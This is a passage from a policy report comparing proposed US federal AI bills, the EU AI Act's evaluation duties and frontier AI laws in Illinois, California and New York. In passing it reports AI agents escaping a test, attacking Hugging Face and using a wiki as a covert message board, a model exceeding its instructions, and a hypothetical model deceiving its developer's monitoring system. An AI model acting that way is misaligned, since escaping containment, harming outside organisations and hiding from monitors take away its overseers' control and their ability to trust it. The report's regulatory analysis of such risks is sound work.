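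If three models arrived on the same day and the NSA had one team that needed 30 days for each, the team would finish the first on day 30 and, by using the extension, the second on day 60. The third model's developer could deploy it after day 60, before the team finished its review on day 90. No report of the bill mentions a queue or a way to pause the deadline, so during a busy period a developer could release a dangerous model before its review was complete.

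The alternative is to make developers wait however long the government takes, which would let officials block a model by never finishing its evaluation. American merger law uses a compromise. Companies planning a large deal must notify regulators and wait, usually for 30 days, and can then go ahead unless the regulators ask for more information or go to court. Congress could similarly pause the deadline when a developer has supplied incomplete information, but not because the NSA is short of staff.

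### Other designs

None of the proposals in this table is law.

| Proposal | Evaluator | Trigger | Consequence | State law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Release or substantial modification of a covered model | Developer generally must implement recommendations before deployment | No override reported | In House committees |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy Department | Deployment of a model trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No deployment without taking part; fines of at least $1 million a day | No override reported | Introduced in the Senate |
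| Great American AI Act | Private auditors overseen by Commerce | Development of frontier models | Published safety framework and audits | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Training with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Audits and reports; reported power to halt dangerous deployments | Overrides new duties in three areas; a revision would keep stricter laws | In House committees, under revision |
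| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | A system capable of "catastrophic harm" | Shutdown or restrictions | No override reported | Introduced in the House |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Still in dispute in September | Release of a model with the most advanced capabilities | Government can block release | Overrides state AI laws | Senate negotiations |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | Imminent risk of catastrophic harm | A judge can suspend the model | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Pitched to lawmakers |

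Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the closest precedent for compulsory government testing. It would require developers to take part in the Energy Department's evaluation programme before releasing a model, and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would also require them to act on the findings. The Energy Department has relevant expertise and secure facilities because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

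The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, relies on audits instead. Released two days after the June order, it would require developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, which auditors overseen by the Commerce Department would check (ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026)). The draft would also establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it over three years, ten times its present budget, though Congress would still have to provide the money (FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). A separate Obernolte bill, which would establish a federal AI centre, passed the House Science Committee on 25 June, a week after he introduced it (AIP's *AI Security and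 Innovation Act of 2026* (2026)).

The House Democrats' AI commission, which Gottheimer co-chairs, opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). By mid-June, groups representing industry, civil society and labour also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. Its duties vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*), and large developers would need independent audits. After the Hugging Face attack, one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in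 FRONTIER Act*). Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act also lets the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Officials would need evidence about the model itself to use that power well, and an audit of the company's controls may not provide it.

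The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act at a later stage. The Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill just after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Lieu argued that the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", in remarks published by his office. A shutdown power can deal with dangers that testers missed, but only after someone notices them. It would also do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

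In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some releases, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the extent of this power was still under discussion in September. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

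Developers have also made proposals. OpenAI has proposed that a company make a safety case before it continues a frontier training run, which would come earlier than any review before release. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October, focuses on when the government may intervene. The government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

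Anthropic's threshold would be hard to meet with test results alone, because a capability evaluation can show that a model could help someone build a weapon but rarely that anyone is about to do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Whether the NSA should do the testing

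Gottheimer said on 17 November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Clearances do matter for the most sensitive tests, such as those that draw on intelligence about foreign weapons programmes. But many useful tests need no classified information, and people outside government can hold clearances too.

His point about capacity is harder to assess, because nobody outside the NSA knows how many models it could examine at once. Private testers such as Irregular already do substantial work. When Gottheimer discussed funding, he asked for more support for CISA's defensive work, and MeriTalk reports no new money for the reviews in his bill. The NSA's expertise in cyberattacks doesn't necessarily extend to virology, but CAISI already runs biological tests, so the regulations could give it that part of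 the review. The reviewers could also use private testers' findings, provided the NSA kept its own access to the model.

The NSA's judgement could keep a product off the market, and because the review is classified, the public might never learn why. The developer would receive recommendations, so it would know what it had to change. Congress could require the NSA to publish a short summary of each review, much as Britain's AISI publishes its results.

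### Delay, China and open-weight models

Critics of the June order feared that reviews would let Chinese developers catch up, and the bill's review, which is compulsory and twice as long, strengthens that concern. A delay also keeps the best tools from defenders, as OpenAI complained when officials limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners. If giving a model to trusted partners counted as deployment under the bill, software maintainers would also have to wait for the NSA's review.

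Gottheimer replies that the purpose is to "win the race the right way". He has some support from AISI's estimate that the leading open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind on cyber capability. A two-month release delay would use up only part of that lead, and American developers could use their newest models internally in the meantime if the bill covered only outside access. Reviews after every modification would set developers back more.

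Review before release matters most for open-weight models, but the NSA could not rely on its usual options, such as asking for stronger filters or identity checks, because users can remove filters and run the model themselves. If a model were dangerous enough, the only effective recommendation might be not to publish the weights. The bill could then act as a ban on some open releases, while foreign developers remained free to publish similar models. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but private companies could still download them.

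### When a judge becomes involved

The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft involve the courts at different points. Under the Senate draft, the government blocks a model first and the company then challenges the decision, so the model presumably stays unavailable during the case unless a judge intervenes. Anthropic's draft requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before anyone suspends the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that, under Anthropic's draft, no other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own.

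That would make it much harder for the government to repeat what it did to Anthropic in June, and Anthropic obviously has an interest in preventing a repeat. A right to sue afterwards may give a developer little protection. In Anthropic's case, the Commerce Department lifted the export controls a week after an Anthropic customer sued, long before an ordinary lawsuit would have ended. But waiting for a judge could be disastrous if a developer were about to publish the weights of a dangerous model. Congress could allow a short emergency order that expires unless a judge confirms it within days.

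Reports on the American AI Security Act do not describe a special route of appeal. A developer could probably challenge a recommendation under general administrative law, although judges tend to defer to officials on national security. Even an expedited case could take longer than the 60-day review.

### Overriding state laws

Most of the bills that set national rules for developers would also override some state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FTC proposed a statement in July 2026 that existing federal rules override some of these laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such power (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President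 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

The Great American AI Act draft would have stopped states from requiring tests before release but left them free to regulate how people use AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). The draft itself relied on developers' frameworks and private audits, and states could not have added their own testing requirements for three years. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year ban, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down other state measures. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

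Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that companies need a consistent standard in all 50 states and that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. The association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mainly from extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's assumptions about how much AI adoption would increase. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging the cost of a few duties on frontier developers.

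The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Courts or officials would then have to decide which law is stricter, which is difficult if, for example, a state requires more frequent audits of fewer risks. Companies would also lose much of the uniformity they want from a federal law, which could make Republican votes harder to win. By the end of November Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him.

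## The European Union's evaluation duties for general-purpose AI models

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress has been debating. Since 2 August 2025 its AI Act, agreed in 2024, has required developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models they offer in the EU, wherever the developers are based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office, and on 2 August 2026 it gained the power to fine companies that don't comply. The Act doesn't require developers to get approval before they release a model.

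### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act calls developers "providers". All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for models with "systemic risk". Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the legal definition, which covers risks that come from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely. These risks may affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

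A model can enter this category in two ways. First, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The general threshold in Biden's 2023 order was ten times as high.

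The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission can hear about a model before training ends. A provider can contest the classification but must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

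The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel (European Commission, *Article 51*). It then considers criteria beyond computing power, such as the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*). It can therefore designate a capable model that took little computing power to train, but only if the model is general-purpose. A specialised model trained only on DNA sequences would probably not qualify.

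Open-weight models get no automatic exemption, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). By contrast, the August framework in Washington reportedly excludes them.

### High-risk systems

"High-risk" is a separate category in the Act, based on what an AI system is used for. It includes systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control safety functions in medical devices and lifts. A small program that ranks CVs can be high-risk without posing systemic risk. If a company builds such a program on GPT-6 Astra, the company has the high-risk duties and OpenAI has the duties for the underlying model.

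An EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)). The dates for general-purpose models' duties did not change, although providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

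### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties:

- **Evaluation.** It must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail or cause harm.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model, in the words of RGPD's *Article 55*.
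- **Incident reporting.** It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay.
- **Cybersecurity.** It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure that the model runs on.

The article doesn't name particular tests or scores. A Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and other interested groups.

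### What the Code asks for

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begins with a framework, a document in which the provider explains how it will assess and control systemic risks. The provider must confirm its framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. If a provider used all the time allowed, the AI Office would have about a week to read the framework before the release.

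The framework must also describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the provider's release decisions. This could require OpenAI to tell the EU how White House requests affect its releases, which no American law requires it to disclose publicly.

A provider must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. This list is much broader than the June order's cyber benchmark. It also includes loss of control, which the reported terms of the American AI Security Act leave out.

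For each risk, the provider works out scenarios in which the harm could happen. It then uses tests of the model, past incidents and forecasts to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It runs light, often automated tests at chosen points throughout the model's life and must complete a full assessment before release.

**Acceptance criteria.** The provider decides how much risk is acceptable. It defines tiers of risk, justifies them and describes the safeguards it would need at each one, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their policies. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. If the assessment shows an unacceptable risk, the provider must add safeguards and reassess the model.

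The provider sends the AI Office a model report covering the risks, the safeguards, the external evaluations and its reasons for going ahead. The report is normally due by the time of release. But if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The public could therefore have access to a model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the full report.

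Qualified external evaluators must also assess the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says the provider must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. An outside tester would need this kind of access to check whether a model recognises a test or hides its intentions.

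A provider can skip the external evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the safety comparison relies partly on benchmark scores. Two models can have similar scores and still differ in how often they exceed their instructions, so a model could qualify for the first exception despite having the kind of fault that AISI found in Astra. The second exception may apply most often when many developers are releasing models at once, because few organisations can do these evaluations.

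After release, the provider must monitor the model and update its report if something materially weakens the case for the model's safety. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed. It must review the framework every year, or sooner after a serious incident or near-miss that suggests the risks are unacceptable. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days after a provider learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

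### Signatories and other companies

The Code is voluntary. Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed it. In the summer of 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

A company that doesn't sign the Code still has all the duties in Article 55. Unless it follows an approved European standard, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" (*Article 55*). In practice, it has to design its own way of meeting the duties and persuade the AI Office that this is good enough. For companies that do sign, Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

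EU law requires evaluation but leaves the decision to release with the provider. A provider can release its model on the day it files its report, and the AI Office doesn't have to reply. By contrast, the American AI Security Act would make a developer wait up to 60 days for the NSA.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission can intervene before or after it finds a breach. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out its powers under the Act:

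| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model or have others evaluate it, and demand access |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce risks; restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

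The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model or giving misleading information. Before ordering a restriction or recall, it normally holds talks with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. This process is slower than the US Commerce Department's letter, which took Fable 5 off the market within hours, but it gives the provider a chance to fix the problem first.

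### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety. About 20 received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

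The safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that a company can ignore a first request without an immediate fine. The Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine the company for failing to answer.

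The Commission initially refused to name the recipients. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's attacks on outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were the August ones or later ones.

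Incident reporting has been uneven. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. But OpenAI had not reported a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged that the report, which the Act required, was missing. The reporting duty already applied in May, although the Commission could not yet issue fines.

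European officials have also begun testing models. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

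However, the EU's access to models can depend on the US government. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export controls, and that an unnamed EU official admitted this could happen again. EU law could even require a provider to give the Commission access while American law forbids it.

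On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Coverage up to early December reports no fine under these rules and no order restricting a model. The Future of Life Institute's Risto Uuk, quoted by Soares, said the information requests were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

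### Models that have not been released

The Act leaves unclear whether the Commission can act against a model that its developer is still testing, a question the summer's incidents raised. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of this question.

The Commission says that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Regnier added that the Commission can enforce the law during testing if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Article 55 supports him because it includes risks from a model's development.

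Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports their argument, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, notes that the Act is product legislation, focused on the moment when a company puts a product on the market.

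The Commission's stronger powers are poorly suited to unreleased models, whoever is right, because it can't recall a model that isn't on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a provider could also say it had shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators specify measures they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider fixes a safety problem. The Code gives them some basis for this, since its signatories have promised to reassess their risks after serious incidents. A fine would still hurt a company whose faulty model never went on sale.

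### Objections

Industry critics of a draft of the Code said that six-monthly reports would divert safety engineers to redundant paperwork. They also thought the draft went too far in asking companies to give external evaluators enough time, engineering help and computing power. The final Code lets providers reuse earlier assessments that are still valid and skip the six-monthly update if a model hasn't changed. It also lets small companies comply in simpler ways. The leading developers already do much of this work, so for them the Code mainly adds reporting and outside access. Virkkunen thinks that models are becoming harder to assess and that evaluators need both expertise and enough time.

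The compute threshold may add to the burden as training becomes cheaper, because more models will cross 10<sup>25</sup> operations while falling further behind the frontier. The Commission can amend the threshold as technology develops (Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*), but until it does, providers of less advanced models have to argue for an exemption.

A more serious objection is that providers write the criteria they have to meet. A provider with a high tolerance for risk could follow the Code carefully and still release a model that a stricter company would hold back. The AI Office can at least see the criteria and the reasons for them, and every updated framework must list what changed and why. If Anthropic's framework for the EU uses its CB-2 threshold, for example, the AI Office should learn of a change like the one in May directly from the company. The AI Office can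 also test a model and order changes if the provider's criteria are too lax, but it has to find the problem first, and the model may already be on sale by then.

That depends on the AI Office's capacity. It has about 125 staff, who also work on copyright, documentation and other parts of the Act, and both Benifei and Pandit want it to have more people and technical expertise. The Commission says its rules are "fully fit for purpose". It can draw on ENISA and a scientific panel of 60 experts, and the Act lets it appoint outsiders to evaluate models. Only about ten companies received safety questions, so 125 people may be enough to read the reports, but testing every important release independently would take far more people.

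Some critics also doubt that the Commission is willing to confront American companies while Trump opposes regulation of the industry. It did fine Google €890 million in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Restricting a leading AI model would be harder, because European businesses that had built products on it would lose access too.

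## State laws in Illinois, California and New York

Illinois, California and New York also regulate frontier developers and, like the EU, let the company decide whether to release a model. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some duties under Illinois's law begin in 2027 and the rest in 2028. The three laws have much in common, but only Illinois's requires an outside audit.

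### Which developers and risks the laws cover

The laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. New York and Illinois count fine-tuning and other later training toward the total, as well as the original training. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

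Only a few models exceed the computing threshold so far, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm says the laws apply to any developer, wherever based, whose models are available to users in the three states.

The laws are concerned with "catastrophic risk". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

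- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or murder that would be a crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York uses the same definition. Neither state's list includes the manipulation of people, which the EU's Code of Practice does.

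Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Unlike large developers, they don't have to publish a risk assessment. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore release a powerful model without publishing anything about its dangers. The main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers.

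### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, each framework must explain how the company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects the weights of unreleased models and governs its own use of its models.

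Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies of this kind, but SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Legal enforcement makes a company's promises more credible but also gives the company a reason to promise less.

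When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025).

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This covers models that the public has never used, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI. However, officials receive only summaries, and only of assessments that the company has chosen to make. The summaries are confidential, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law.

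Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. The office must publish its first anonymised annual report on incidents by 1 January 2027. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

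### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with text much closer to California's law.

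New York's amended law (New York State Senate, 2026) requires developers to publish a framework, issue a transparency report at deployment and regularly summarize the risks from internal use. Its wording is slightly more demanding than that of California and Illinois. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas the other two states require a description of how it "approaches" them. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, while California allows 15 days.

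New York also requires large developers to register. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and has paid its share of the law's running costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but no information about what the model can do. The company must renew it at least every two years.

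A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company in this category. For more serious failures, such as hiding an incident or not following its framework, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The new office can write regulations requiring more reports, including details of what a company learned after an incident, so New York's law could become more demanding without another vote in the legislature.

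### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. It copies much of the other two laws, including New York's 72-hour deadline and registration duty, but requires developers to renew their registration every year. The framework duty and the annual audit duty both start on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. In July, DLA Piper (2026) found that no other AI law in the United States required an outside audit, although Virginia had ordered a study of such audits.

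The auditor checks whether a company has complied with the section of the Act that covers the company's framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and public statements about risk. The audit report must explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor would check it only through what the framework says about handling incidents.

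The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. It gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can require the auditor to read those versions on site without taking notes or making copies.

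The auditor delivers its report to the company. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Officials can ask to see the report, but the company may still remove trade secrets and security details, so the auditor may see important evidence that the state does not.

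SB 315 also requires large developers to let staff who work on safety incidents report dangers anonymously, to update those who report every month on the response, and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Such a system would have made it harder for OpenAI's directors to remain unaware of the warnings that executives reportedly ignored before the Hugging Face attack. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

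### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who assess AI companies. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show they have the expertise to assess AI risks. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove them, for example after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

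Developers do not need an audit to develop or deploy a model, according to the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence, so a developer might pay for one to strengthen its defence.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law must register first. The state must say publicly that it does not endorse the registered auditors.

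Unlike the Accord, the law sets rules on auditor independence, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces. An auditor can't review a system or control that it helped design, and its staff can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Someone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

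AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose what they could not check. If a company withheld logs, the auditor would have to note that in the report. The report goes to the company, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

### A launch and an incident in 2028

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue launches a frontier model on Wednesday 1 March 2028, when all three states' main duties will be in force. At 9 am on Monday 3 April, its staff learn that the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system during ordinary work, in a way that clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. If the laws have not changed by then, the developer would have to do the following:

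| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Publish a framework | Publish a framework and register | Publish a framework and register |
| By 1 March | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report with machine-readable risk summaries |
| After the incident | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by 18 April | Report to the Department of Financial Services' office by 9 am on 6 April | Report to the emergency agency and the Attorney General by 9 am on 6 April |
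| During the year | Send summaries of internal-use risks | Send summaries of internal-use risks | Send summaries of internal-use risks and hire an auditor |

If the incident created an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, by 9 am on 4 April.

At launch, the developer publishes its test results on its own website and doesn't have to send them to any of the three states. The results may be due before the public gets the model, because New York and Illinois treat letting outsiders use a model as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model (Illinois also exempts research). Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview mainly to find flaws in their own software, so the developer of a similar programme would probably have to publish its results.

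Many worrying incidents would not have to go to New York or Illinois at all. Their laws define a critical safety incident as one of the following:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- a loss of control that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to defeat its developer's controls, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it.

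The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and, as far as is known, did far less than $1 billion in damage. A similar attack would be reportable only if the agents had also deceived their developer in this way. The definition mainly covers disasters and their clearest warning signs, so state officials could miss many of the smaller failures that come before a disaster.

### What the states require before release

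None of the three laws names a test that a developer must run. A large developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and then do what it has described. Skipping a biological weapons test before a release therefore breaks the law only if the developer committed to that test in its framework. Using outside evaluators is also optional unless the framework commits the developer to it, since a transparency report can state that none took part.

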